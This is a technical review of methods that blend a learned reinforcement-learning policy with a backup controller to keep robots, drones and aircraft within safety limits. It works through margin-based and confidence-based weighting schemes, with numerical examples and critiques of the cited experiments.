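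Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, in effect solve an inequality like Lemma 2 for the size of the learned part. Their baseline for a six-jointed robot arm plans ahead with a model, estimates outside torques and cancels them. A neural network adds torques to cancel what is left over. Let e be the size of the tracking error, which combines the errors in joint angles and speeds. The analysis assumes that at each step the baseline lowers an energy function by at least 9.65e², and that each unit of uncancelled torque raises it by at most 2.02. The learned torque may then be no larger than

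(9.65/2.02) × (e² − 0.05²),

and it must be zero when e is below 0.05. The learned policy gets *more* authority as the error grows, because the baseline's pull towards the target grows with the square of the error.

This limit proved too strict to be useful. At an error of 0.1, it allows about 0.04 newton-metres, while the leftover disturbances were on the scale of whole newton-metres. Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied the limit by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. By their formula, the error is then guaranteed to settle within a radius of √(0.05² + 2.02 × 3/9.65), or about 0.79, which is about 16 times as large as before.

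Even this figure depends on optimistic assumptions. The two constants are the 10th and 90th percentiles of values from simulation, so some simulated steps violated them. The original radius of 0.05 also requires the baseline to leave no more than about 0.012 newton-metres uncancelled, and in practice it left far more. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that larger disturbances widen the region in which the error settles.

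The experiments give more practical support for the relaxed limit. When an adversary replaced the learned policy and pushed as hard as it could in the direction of the disturbance, the limit kept the error from growing as it did without the limit. On the real arm, the trained policy reduced the mean tracking error from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres on a circular path and from 27.8 to 23.1 on a figure of eight. The limit also helped during training, when the reward temporarily collapsed in a version without it.

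Another approach restricts what the learned part responds to. Kirsch, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *Boosting the transient performance of reference tracking controllers with neural networks*, start from a controller that already makes a system follow a reference path. Their software predicts the next state with a model, subtracts the prediction from the measured state, and treats the difference as an outside disturbance. A neural network computes a correction from the record of these disturbances and the reference path.

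If the model is exact, the correction cannot influence the estimated disturbances, so it creates no new feedback loop that could become unstable. The correction can be large at first, but it must decay when the disturbances do (for example, in the sense that its squares have a finite sum). The tracking error then decays as well. Kirsch and colleagues also prove the converse, that every controller with this tracking property can be written in this form.

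With an inexact model, part of the correction's own effect looks like a disturbance, and the network responds to it again. The network's *gain*, which is the most it can amplify a difference between two input signals, must then be less than

1/(gain of the model error × (gain of the system + 1)).

For example, if the system has a gain of 4 and the model error has a gain of 0.1, the network's gain must be less than 2. If the model error's gain is 0.5 instead, the limit drops to 0.4. A less accurate model therefore restricts the network more, even with the same baseline controller.

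Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, extend this approach to networks that units can join or leave, such as small electricity grids. Their neural controllers keep the overall gain within a chosen limit for every setting of the trainable parameters, so ordinary training can be used without testing or correcting each update. In one version, when a unit joins or leaves, only the units whose connections have changed need to adjust their gains. In a case study of a direct-current microgrid, the neural controllers improved the voltage response to changes in load and layout.

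The basic stability guarantee of Saccani and colleagues again assumes an exact model and a network that is already stable without the neural controllers. It also guarantees only that disturbances eventually die away. A large temporary correction could still push a voltage outside its permitted range, so a system with hard limits needs a separate guarantee that it stays within them.

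## Weights set by closeness to the edge of the safe set

If the weight w on the backup controller reaches 1 at the edge of a safe set, the backup controller's proof applies there. Further inside, w can be close to 0, so the learned policy acts almost freely. This kind of blend therefore guarantees that the system stays inside the set whatever the learned policy proposes, but it does not keep actions close to those of the backup controller.

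### Finding the edge

The safe set contains only permitted states from which the backup controller can still recover. Singletary and colleagues identify these states by simulation while the machine operates. They start from a small *backup set*, which the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. At each moment, the software simulates the backup controller taking over immediately and acting alone for a fixed time T, the *horizon*. The current state counts as safe if this simulated run, or *rollout*, never breaks a limit and ends in the backup set.

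The *margin* h of the current state is the smallest safety margin along the rollout, including the margin by which the rollout's last state lies inside the backup set. The safe set is the set of all states with h ≥ 0, and its edge is where h = 0.

*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A cart moves along a line towards a wall at position 0, and the action is its acceleration, between −1 and 1. The backup controller always brakes fully (−1), and the learned policy always accelerates fully towards the wall (+1). The backup set contains the states in which the cart has not passed the wall and is not moving towards it.

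Suppose the cart is at −1 and moving towards the wall at speed 1. Under full braking it stops after one second, at −0.5, and then moves away. With a horizon of three seconds, the rollout ends well inside the backup set, so h = 0.5. With a horizon of only one second, the rollout ends with the cart at a standstill, on the edge of the backup set, so h = 0. A horizon that is too short therefore makes the safe set smaller than necessary.

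With a long enough horizon, the margin of a cart approaching the wall at speed s is its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance, s²/2. At position −0.4 and speed 1, the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The cart is still on the permitted side, but it can no longer stop before the wall.

Only the backup set needs a proof in advance, because the rollout checks the rest of the manoeuvre. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, take advantage of this by using reinforcement learning to train the part of the backup controller that steers the system into the backup set. Inside the set, a simple controller with a Lyapunov proof takes over. In simulation, the trained backups could recover from many more states than hand-designed ones, and the method worked on a drone model with ten state variables. (It uses an optimization-based filter rather than a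 blend.)

### From margin to weight

Singletary and colleagues set the weight to

w = exp(−k × max(0, h)).

It is 1 at the edge and beyond it, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. The constant k determines how late the backup controller intervenes. For the cart at −1 with speed 1 and k = 2, w = exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the executed action is 0.37 × (−1) + 0.63 × 1, or about 0.26. The cart is still accelerating, but much less than the learned policy wants. Other margins give:

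| Margin h | w at k = 2 | Executed action | w at k = 10 | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.96 | practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.73 | practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.64 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

As the cart approaches the wall at speed s, its margin shrinks at the rate 2s(1 − w). This rate falls to zero as w approaches 1, so the margin keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Solving the equations for k = 2 shows that the cart stops about 0.017 short of the wall, where w is 0.97.

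### Why the system cannot leave the set

The first of the proof's two parts shows that the safe set is forward invariant under the backup controller alone. If the system starts at a state with h ≥ 0 and follows the backup controller for a while, the rest of the original rollout breaks no limit and ends in the backup set, where the system stays. A new rollout from the later state therefore passes the same test, so that state is also in the safe set. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) gives this argument in full.

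Suppose the blended system leaves the safe set. Since h changes continuously, there is a last moment at which h = 0, after which h is negative for some time. During that time w = 1, so the system follows the backup controller, starting from a state in the safe set. The first part of the proof shows that the system then cannot leave the safe set, which is a contradiction.

The proof holds whatever the learned policy proposes. To cancel the backup controller's influence, a learner would have to exaggerate its proposals by an amount that grows without limit as w approaches 1, and at the edge of the safe set no proposal has any effect. The proof also covers the vehicle whose averaged steering headed straight for an obstacle. The average may still point at the obstacle for a while, but the margin then shrinks, and the backup controller takes over while it can still steer around the obstacle.

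The proof requires the system to start in the safe set. In one of Rabiee and Hoagg's simulations, a pendulum starts in a permitted position from which the backup controller cannot recover it. The pendulum leaves the permitted range even though the backup controller has full control throughout, and a longer horizon would not have helped. The proof also requires an exact model, because otherwise the rollout does not show what the backup controller would do.

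Singletary and colleagues also require the controllers to be *Lipschitz*, meaning that a small change in the state can change the action by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This ensures that the equations of motion have a unique solution. A hard switch at the edge breaks this condition, and the system may then switch back and forth infinitely often.

The proof assumes continuous time, but a computer updates the action at intervals. With k = 2, speed 1 and an update every hundredth of a second, the cart's margin shrinks by at most about 4% per update, so it stays positive. With a switch at h = 0 instead, the margin could fall by 0.02 before the next update, which may take the cart past the edge.

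The software also checks each rollout only at separate points in time, so the system could break a limit between them. Rabiee and Hoagg compensate with an extra margin equal to half the product of the time between points, the greatest speed of the state, and the greatest rate at which the safety margin can change with the state. If these three values are 0.1 seconds, 2 and 1, the extra margin is 0.1. Without it, they prove only that a system that reaches the edge of the set calculated from those points is back in that set within one interval.

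### Racing drones

Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, tested this kind of blend on a small racing drone with a human pilot. (In this paper, λ is the pilot's share, 1 − w.) The drone was permitted to fly within a box. If it was too close to a side of the box, the backup controller moved it away before stopping it. Otherwise, a drone that stopped at the edge would stay there with w near 1, and the pilot could not fly it away.

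They also changed the formula to divide h by the drone's speed towards the barrier, because a k small enough for gentle braking at 100 km/h would interfere too much with slow flight near the edge. (The paper says that smooth braking needs a large k, but its formula implies the opposite.) The new weight is not continuous when the drone is at a standstill exactly on the edge, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

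In one flight, the drone approached a virtual barrier at 104 km/h. It began braking 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short, although the pilot kept trying to push it through. In another, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell until it reached 60 km/h, then came to a stop 1.8 metres above the ground. In four more flights, the pilot tested a barrier two to four times per flight. The drone never left the box, and the pilot always kept some control.

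The calculations took about 350 microseconds per update on a ten-gram microcontroller, which ran them 400 times a second. The flights matched the simulations well, except that the simulated drone fell faster because the model left out air resistance. This is good evidence that the method works when the model is accurate, though the tests covered one drone and a fairly simple box.

### Pilots against an F-16

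Singletary and colleagues ran their later tests with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. They flew fourteen test scenarios in five flights in September 2024, with the pilot trying to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft and pilot). The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. For the *geofence*, a virtual wall around restricted airspace, the margin was based on time to collision rather than distance.

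The rollouts used a much simplified aircraft model with eight state variables. The aircraft was a point mass flying without wind, and its nose always pointed in its direction of travel. Singletary and colleagues tuned the backup controller using simulations and pilots' comments on how it felt.

In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to force it through the ceiling and then the floor, but it stayed within both limits. The weight on the backup dropped quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit, and it never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control.

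In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. The system gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. For about 25 seconds the pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the restricted side, but w was close to 1 and the aircraft hardly responded. Other tests combined the limits. In the longest, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the geofence, altitude floor and load limits for ten minutes, but the aircraft never crossed the fence or went below the floor.

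Singletary and colleagues report success in all fourteen scenarios, but the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The software enforced these limits, 0.2 and 4 g in the first test, by clipping the commands rather than through the blend, and the real actuators overshot in a way that the simplified actuator model did not predict. An extra margin or a better model could prevent this.

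The paper reports several other limitations. The system began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and there were no limits on pitch or angle of attack to prevent this. The transition into the turn at the geofence could have been more gradual. The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits.

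In all the flights, the method supervised human pilots, although the paper presents it as suitable for AI pilots too. The proof does not distinguish between them, but a learned policy could change its commands much faster than a person, which would make errors in the actuator model matter more. The paper reports no comparison flights with a switching system, so the flights do not show how much the blending itself contributed.

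### Oscillation near the edge

The bouncing is a known weakness of the method. After the cart stops 0.017 short of the wall, where w is 0.97, the backup controller pushes it back to −0.77, where the learned policy is strong enough to turn it round. The cart then returns to −0.12, retreats to −0.61 and advances to −0.17. The swings shrink slowly around −0.35, where w is one half and the two proposals cancel.

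The weight w depends on the size of the margin, not on whether the margin is shrinking. Once the cart is moving away from the wall, its margin is its distance from the wall. The blend then acts like a spring without friction, pushing harder the closer the cart is to the wall, regardless of its speed.

In a simulation by van Wijk and colleagues, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second tried to cross a geofence. The blend stopped it from crossing, but the weight swung between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rocked heavily from side to side. Tamas Molnar and Aaron Ames, who were part of this team, also worked on the F-16 tests. The F-16 paper cites the new method as an early step towards reducing the oscillations.

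The drone paper reports the opposite result. On a simulated inverted pendulum with settings that let it approach the edge quickly, an optimization-based filter oscillated and the blend did not. Singletary and colleagues attribute the filter's oscillation to numerical problems in the optimization. The blend probably did better here because the pendulum's backup controller responds to speed as well as position, which provides damping that the cart's constant braking does not. So the choice of backup controller may matter as much as the weight.

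Designers can also let w rise more steeply near the edge or use a more forceful backup manoeuvre. The F-16 team rejected both because either would have taken more control from the pilot.

### The smallest sufficient weight

Van Wijk and colleagues calculate the smallest w that keeps the system safe, instead of reading it off a fixed curve. Every point on the rollout has a safety margin, which the next action will raise or lower. No margin m may fall faster than αm, where α is a constant chosen by the designer. A margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

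For a given point on the rollout, let L be the slack in this rule under the learned action, which is the permitted rate of fall minus the actual one. Let B be the slack under the backup action. The slack under the blend is wB + (1 − w)L. If L is negative and B is not, the smallest weight that makes this zero is

w = −L/(B − L).

The method calculates this for each point that needs it and uses the largest result, or 0 if the learned action already obeys the rule everywhere. For a suitable α, w = 1 always satisfies the rule, so a solution always exists.

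For the cart at −1 with speed 1 and α = 2, the critical point is where the rollout comes closest to the wall, with a margin of 0.5. The margin there may fall at a rate of at most 1. It falls at a rate of 2 under the learned action, so L = −1, and does not change under the backup action, so B = 1. The smallest weight is therefore 1/2, compared with 0.37 from the exponential formula. At α = 5 the smallest weight is 0, so it depends on α, which the designer still has to tune.

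For a cart standing still at the wall, the exponential formula gives w = 1 and pushes the cart back, while the new method gives w = 1/2, so the two proposals cancel and the cart stays where it is. In simulations by van Wijk and colleagues, the cart and the aircraft both moved smoothly up to the limit without oscillating.

The method still uses one weight for all parts of the action. If only an aircraft's roll command is dangerous, the method also mixes in the backup controller's load factor. Separate weights would avoid this, but they have no simple formula, so the software would have to solve an optimization problem.

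### Comparison with switching and optimization

An optimization-based filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which need not lie between the two proposals. This matters most when the system moves along an edge. If a drone is flying beside a wall at w = 0.9, a blend passes on only a tenth of the pilot's command, including the harmless part that moves the drone along the wall. The filter can remove just the part that points at the wall. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge this advantage in the drone paper and expect it to matter for avoiding collisions in races.

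The method of van Wijk and colleagues requires more computation than the exponential blend. For an aircraft model with eight state variables, the exponential blend simulates eight equations along the rollout, while their method simulates 24. The standard optimization-based filter simulates 72 because it has to calculate how every state variable affects every other, and it then has to solve the optimization problem too.

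That problem may also have no solution if the actuators are too weak to satisfy all the constraints at once. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Alan and De Schutter, 2025) gives conditions under which a solution always exists for a smooth approximation of the margin. Rabiee and Hoagg combine a similar approximation with blending. Their controller executes the optimized action while the margin and the range of possible solutions are both large, and gradually shifts to the backup action as either shrinks toward zero.

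Switching is the simplest alternative. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, simulated a spacecraft with speed limits under four filters. Two used a formula for the safe set and two used rollouts. These are the average computing times relative to the fastest filter:

| How the filter finds the safe set | Switching | Optimization |
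|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Rollouts | 11.31 | 13.33 |

Most of the computation went into the rollouts, which a blend also needs. All four filters kept the spacecraft safe, but the switching filter with rollouts switched rapidly between its two controllers. The optimization-based filters intervened earlier and more smoothly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) finds the same contrast between abrupt and gradual intervention on a system like the cart.

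More recent switching methods interfere much less. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three filters on a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it, faster than the robot could move, and the backup controller drove the robot into a side pocket. One switching method, model predictive shielding, checks whether the robot could follow its task controller for one more step and then still reach safety. Another, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the task controller could act before a safe switch, up to ten seconds here. The averages over five trials were:

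| Filter | Time with the task controller's action unchanged | Computing time | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization-based | 28.8% | 10.33 ms | no |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 1.31 ms | no |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | 10.86 ms | yes |

Running gatekeeper's checks in parallel cut its time to 1.30 ms. The two unsuccessful filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket because they only checked whether it would be safe if the backup controller took over immediately or one step later. Gatekeeper's checks showed that the robot would be safe if it carried on and switched later.

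Kim and colleagues did not test a blend. An exponential blend would score 0% on their measure because its weight is never exactly zero, even though most of its changes might be tiny. But the blend has the same underlying weakness, since its margin comes from an immediate backup run. In their highway simulation, the car's own lane was clear, and the backup manoeuvre was a change to an empty lane on the far side of a moving obstacle. The optimization-based filter and model predictive shielding both started unnecessary lane changes, while gatekeeper drove straight on. A blend would probably have steered partway into the same lane change.

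## Weights set by confidence in the learned policy

A weight based on the safety margin does not depend on how good the learned policy is, so an excellent policy and an unsafe one get the same w near the edge of the safe set. The software also needs a model good enough to simulate the backup controller. The alternative is to set w from the learned policy's record, giving the policy more control where it has done well and less where it has done badly. The resulting guarantees are weaker, and the strongest of them do not depend on the record reflecting the policy's quality.

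### Errors in value prediction

Cheng and colleagues measure confidence by how well the learner predicts its own returns. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s. One step later, the system has earned a reward r and reached a state s′, where the policy chooses a′. The critic can now make a better-informed estimate of the same return, r + γQ(s′, a′). The difference between the two estimates is the *temporal-difference error*,

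δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The blend then uses

λ = λ_max(1 − exp(−C|δ|)) and w = λ/(1 + λ),

where C and λ_max are constants that the designer has to tune. For example, take γ = 0.99, C = 0.1 and λ_max = 4. Suppose the critic predicts a return of −50, the step earns −10.5, and the next prediction is −40. Then δ = −10.5 − 39.6 + 50 = −0.1, and w is about 0.04. If the next prediction is −60 instead, δ = −19.9 and w is about 0.78. The weight can never exceed λ_max/(1 + λ_max), here 0.8, so the backup controller never takes over completely.

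The software has to use the error from the previous step, because the current step's error depends on a state the system has not reached yet. Cheng and colleagues consider this reasonable because successive states are normally close together.

In the experiments, the adaptive weight gave high rewards with low variance on the cart-pole, and it did well on car-following without a search for the best fixed λ. These and the racing results are decent evidence that the rule helps learning, but it has two serious problems as a safety measure.

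The first problem is that the learned policy gains control when the critic predicts accurately, even if it predicts failure. If the critic correctly predicts that the policy is about to drop the pole, the prediction error δ is zero and the learned policy gets full control. Cheng and colleagues' stability theorem accounts for a varying weight only by using its smallest possible value. That value is zero here, so the theorem guarantees no more than it would for the learned policy alone.

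The other problem is that the temporal-difference error δ can be small even when the predictions are wrong, because it measures only whether successive predictions are consistent with each other. If the critic overestimates every return by 50, the errors in successive predictions almost cancel, and δ changes by only (1 − γ) × 50 = 0.5. With the constants above and no other error, w would be about 0.16.

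### A weight trained to maximise return

Tian and colleagues train a neural network to output the weight for each state. The backup controller in their method uses model predictive control, with the safety limits built into its planning problem. For a backup action u and a learned action v, the network's training target is the weight that maximises

Q(s, wu + (1 − w)v).

This amounts to searching the line between the two actions for the point with the highest estimated return. Suppose Q = −(a − 1)², the backup action is u = 0 and the learned action is v = 3. The best executed action is 1, so the best weight on the backup is 2/3. If the learned policy improves and proposes 1, the best weight is 0. The network outputs a separate weight for each component of the action, so a reactor's feed and heating, for example, can be blended differently.

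Before training on the real task, Tian and colleagues pretrain the network to output at least 0.999 in every state. They then update it with a learning rate 60 times smaller than the policy's.

In their theory, if the critic is exact and each state has its own separately adjustable weight, no update of the weights lowers the expected return from any state. This follows from the performance difference lemma, because no update results in an action with a negative advantage. But once the learned policy is optimal, the weight falls to zero and the backup controller no longer provides protection.

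Tian and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and ended an episode as a failure if the system crossed a safety limit. These are the average numbers of failures in the first 100 training episodes, over five runs:

| Task | Unprotected learning | Residual learning | Backup alone | Blend with learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose, insulin only | 19.0 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose, insulin and glucagon | 59.4 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
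| Chemical reactor | 99.2 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart-pole | 93.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

The blend's zero failures are less impressive given that the backup controller had none either. A network whose output stayed at 0.999 would presumably also have had none. The experiment does show that the method could improve on the backup controller without causing failures during training. After training, the blend regulated all four systems better than the backup did. It matched unprotected learning on the cart-pole and beat it on the other three tasks. On the reactor and the cart-pole, its return fell below the backup's for a few early episodes, which Tian and colleagues attribute to states where the critic's estimates were still too high.

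Such overestimates are a known problem in reinforcement learning. Training favours actions with high estimated returns, so it tends to select those the critic overestimates. Tian and colleagues use two critics and take the lower estimate, which helps, but both critics learn from the same data and may make the same error. If both wrongly rate a dangerous action above the backup action in some rarely visited state, the formula will favour w = 0 there.

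Tian and colleagues argue that rarely visited states contribute few updates, so the weight there should stay near 1. They acknowledge that the formula contains no visit count or measure of uncertainty. The caution comes from the weight's starting value and slow updates. However, a neural network generalises, so training it to output low weights in common states may also lower the weight in states the system has never visited. On the insulin task, the state-dependent weight and a single weight for all states both fell to zero after about the same number of steps, but the return rose more steadily with the state-dependent weight.

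In Cao and colleagues' tests, described earlier, the same kind of weighting led to violations on every task except blood glucose control. The lack of violations in the table is therefore probably due in large part to the tasks and their backup controllers.

### Trusting predictions in a linear system

The theory is cleaner for a simpler problem, in which the untrusted component predicts disturbances instead of choosing actions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, consider a linear system that outside forces push at every step. A black-box tool predicts these forces. One controller plans as if the predictions were correct, and the other ignores them and reacts only to the current state.

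The *competitive ratio* measures a controller's performance as the worst-case ratio of its cost to the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the future. A controller is *consistent* if this ratio is close to 1 when the predictions are perfect, and *robust* if the ratio stays bounded however bad the predictions are. Trusting the predictions fully gives perfect consistency but no robustness, while ignoring them does the reverse.

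If w is the weight on the controller that ignores the predictions, and ε is the total prediction error in suitable units, the ratio for the blend is at most

1 + min{O((1 − w)²ε) + O(w²), O(1) + O((1 − w)²)}.

The first expression is more useful when the predictions are good. The second contains no ε, so the ratio is bounded for every fixed w. If the hidden constants in the first expression are 1, the excess cost (1 − w)²ε + w² is smallest at w = ε/(1 + ε), where it also equals ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 9, the best weight is 0.9, which gives an excess cost of 0.9, compared with 9 under full trust (w = 0) and 1 under no trust (w = 1).

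Nobody knows ε in advance, so Li and colleagues also give a method that tunes the weight during the run. Leaving aside how disturbances carry over from one step to the next, it fits the actual forces to the predicted ones by regression. If the predictions were 2, 2 and 2 and the forces were 1, 1 and 1, the best trust in hindsight is (2 + 2 + 2)/(4 + 4 + 4) = 0.5. The resulting bound is

1 + O(ε)/(Θ(1) + Θ(ε)) + O(variation),

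and its middle term has the same shape as ε/(1 + ε). The last term measures how much the forces and predictions vary over time. It is the price of judging future predictions by past ones, which works well only if conditions change slowly.

In experiments on robot tracking and electric-vehicle charging, the self-tuning method did nearly as well as the best fixed weight chosen afterwards for each level of error. A simpler method follows the predictions until their error passes a threshold and then ignores them. It is also consistent and robust, but it benefits little from predictions of middling quality.

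The instability theorem for averages does not apply here, because both controllers use the same state feedback. They differ only by a correction for the predicted forces, which the blend multiplies by 1 − w. Bad predictions therefore disturb the system without changing its feedback. A general learned policy cannot be separated in this way into shared feedback and a correction.

### Trust that can only fall

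In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues extend the approach to a policy they treat as a black box. The policy is already trained, the system is nonlinear, and there is only one run, with no chance to retrain. Engineers know a linear approximation of the system and design the backup controller from it. The next state is

Ax + Ba + f(x, a),

where x is the state, a is the executed action, and f is everything that the linear model leaves out.

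The learned policy starts with full control, so w = 0. At each later step, the software computes a suggested weight w′ from the data so far, and sets

w_t = max(w′, w_{t−1} + α),

with a maximum of 1. The constant α is a minimum increase, and w can never come down again. The only exception is that w stays where it is if the system is *exactly* at the target.

With α = 0.01, the backup controller has full control after at most 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second. This happens even if the learned policy performs perfectly, because a real system rarely reaches its target exactly. The method is closer to a gradual, permanent handover than to a lasting blend. A designer can choose a smaller α to delay the handover, but this weakens the stability bound.

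For that bound, suppose that on the linear model the backup controller reduces every state to at most κr^t times its original size after t steps, with r below 1. Let K be the matrix that the backup controller multiplies the state by, and let L be the most that f can change per unit of change in the state and action. The state converges to the target exponentially if

L < (1 − r)/(κ(1 + ‖K‖)).

For r = 0.9, κ = 1 and ‖K‖ = 4, L must be below 0.02, so the linear model has to be very accurate. If the backup controller allows temporary growth with κ = 3, the limit drops to about 0.007.

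The condition does not depend on the quality of the learned policy or the suggested weight w′. Convergence follows because the backup controller eventually acts alone on a system that it can stabilise. Before the handover, the bound allows the state to grow by a factor of μ at each step, and μ is larger for a worse policy. With μ = 1.1 and a handover after 100 steps, the state could grow almost 14,000-fold before it starts to shrink. The linear model would still count as stable, but the pole would have fallen and the linear approximation would have failed long before then.

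The cost bound does depend on the learned policy. Suppose that its action is always within ε|x| of the best possible action, where |x| is the distance from the target. If ε and L are small enough, the competitive ratio is at most

w_∞ × M + O(1/(1 − 2‖H‖ε/σ)) + O(L|x₀|).

Here w_∞ is the final weight, M is a constant inherited from the backup controller, H and σ come from the cost function and the linear model, and x₀ is the starting state. The middle term is the cost of the learned policy's errors. It grows without limit as ε approaches σ/(2‖H‖), and beyond that point there is no bound at all. The last term is the cost of nonlinearity. (The published formula for M changes with the unit of cost, which a ratio of two costs cannot do, so only the general form of the bound is informative.)

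The weight w_∞ is 1 unless the system reaches the target exactly, so the backup's constant normally enters the first term at full weight, and a trustworthy policy does not improve the bound by lowering w_∞. The bound also requires the black-box policy to be nearly optimal in every state, which its users cannot check. In the linear problem, by contrast, a bound holds for predictions of any quality.

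Li and colleagues tested the method on electric-vehicle charging with data from a real garage. They trained a policy on sessions from May to August 2019 and ran it on later periods, including one after the pandemic had spread out people's arrival times. The average total rewards were:

| Test period | Learned policy | Adaptive method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,601.9 | 1,489.3 | −7% |
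| February–May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 | +10% |
| May–August 2021 | 1,540.3 | 1,951.2 | +27% |

The loss is modest while the training data is representative and the gain is larger once it is not, as one would hope. However, the backup controller may account for much of the gain in 2021, and the paper gives no rewards for that controller alone. Li and colleagues also note that the task violates some of the theory's assumptions. In the cart-pole experiment, they replaced the fixed minimum increase α with a limit on how fast the weight could shift, so the stability proof does not strictly cover that experiment either.

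When the backup controller's weight cannot fall, a good learned policy that looks bad during a brief disturbance loses its influence for the rest of the run.

### Choosing a policy and still reaching the goal

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, get a similar guarantee without a linear model. Their method needs a trained policy, the critic from its training, and a backup controller that is known to bring the system to a set of goal states and keep it there. At each step the method executes one of the two proposed actions unchanged, so w is always 0 or 1.

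The software stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. If the estimate for the current state exceeds the reference by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy acts and the new estimate becomes the reference. If not, the learned policy acts with a probability that decreases over time, and otherwise the backup controller acts. Inside the goal set, the backup controller always acts.

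The main theorem states that the combined system reaches the goal in the long run with at least the probability guaranteed for the backup controller. The proof shows that the learned policy acts only finitely many times. The critic's output has an upper limit, so it can exceed the reference by ν only finitely often. The probabilities of the random turns have a finite sum, so these turns also stop eventually. After the last learned action, only the backup controller acts, and it reaches the goal from whatever state the system is in.

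This argument holds even if the critic is completely wrong. Malaniya and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the critic's output. Even with noise 200 times as large as ν, the system reached the goal in every trial, although on two of the four tasks the return fell most of the way to what the backup controller achieves alone.

"Eventually" can be longer than an episode. If the critic's estimate starts at −100 and cannot exceed 0, the pendulum task's threshold of about 0.0155 allows some 6,450 improvements, but an episode has only 200 steps. The theorem also covers the most permissive setting, but with a poorly trained policy, the pendulum reached its goal in only 2% of trials at that setting because the episodes ended too soon.

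A more cautious setting, called Guarded, reached the goal in every trial on all four simulated tasks. The returns, with the share of trials that reached the goal in brackets, show what this success could cost:

| Task and quality of the learned policy | Learned policy alone | Backup alone | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak | −1,096 (0%) | −373 (100%) | −376 (100%) |
| Pendulum, strong | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) |
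| Underwater vehicle, weak | −5,824 (5%) | −660 (100%) | −1,889 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, strong | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

With a strong policy, the combination outperformed both the policy and the backup controller on their own. With a weak policy, the underwater vehicle always reached its goal but did almost three times as badly as the backup controller alone. The task penalises time in a contaminated zone, so the vehicle may well have reached its goal by passing through that zone. Malaniya and colleagues state that their method does not prevent violations of safety limits. The theorem holds because the backup controller can recover from every state, but recovering does not undo harm done along the way.

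### Rare failures

Past performance is most misleading for a policy that works well on almost all inputs but fails badly on a few unusual ones. Until one of those inputs arrives, the critic's predictions are accurate and returns are high, so if either sets the backup controller's weight, that weight will be low when the policy fails.

A long record without failures is only limited evidence of safety. Tian and colleagues' experiments contain 500 episodes without a failure for each task. Even if these were independent runs of a fixed blend, they would only rule out failure rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But the blend changed throughout, and the backup controller dominated the early episodes.

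A rule that maximises expected return may also accept rare failures even when its return estimates include them. In Tian and colleagues' cart-pole task, the penalty is 10,000 for a failure and 1,000θ² per step for a lean of θ radians. A failure once in a million runs therefore lowers the expected return by at most 0.01, as much as one step with the pole 0.18° from the vertical. If a lower weight on the backup reduces the expected lean penalties by more than that, it gives a higher expected return. A larger failure penalty would change this trade-off, but only for failures reflected in the critic's learned estimates.

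When the unusual input arrives, a weight based on temporal-difference errors reacts one step late. For example, if the cart from the previous section is moving towards the wall at speed 1 with a margin of zero, full braking would just stop it in time. If the learned policy accelerates for one more step of 0.02 seconds, the margin falls to −0.04 and a collision is unavoidable. The network of Tian and colleagues reacts in time only if it outputs a high weight for that particular state. The methods of Li and Malaniya do better late in a run because the backup controller has taken over, but early on they are vulnerable in the same way.

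Where engineers can compute a safety margin, they can calculate both a margin-based weight and a confidence-based weight, then apply the larger one. The proof for margin-based weights mainly requires that w equal 1 at and beyond the edge of the safe set, and taking the larger weight preserves this. A poor record for the learned policy then makes the system more cautious than the margin alone would, but a good record cannot remove the protection at the edge.

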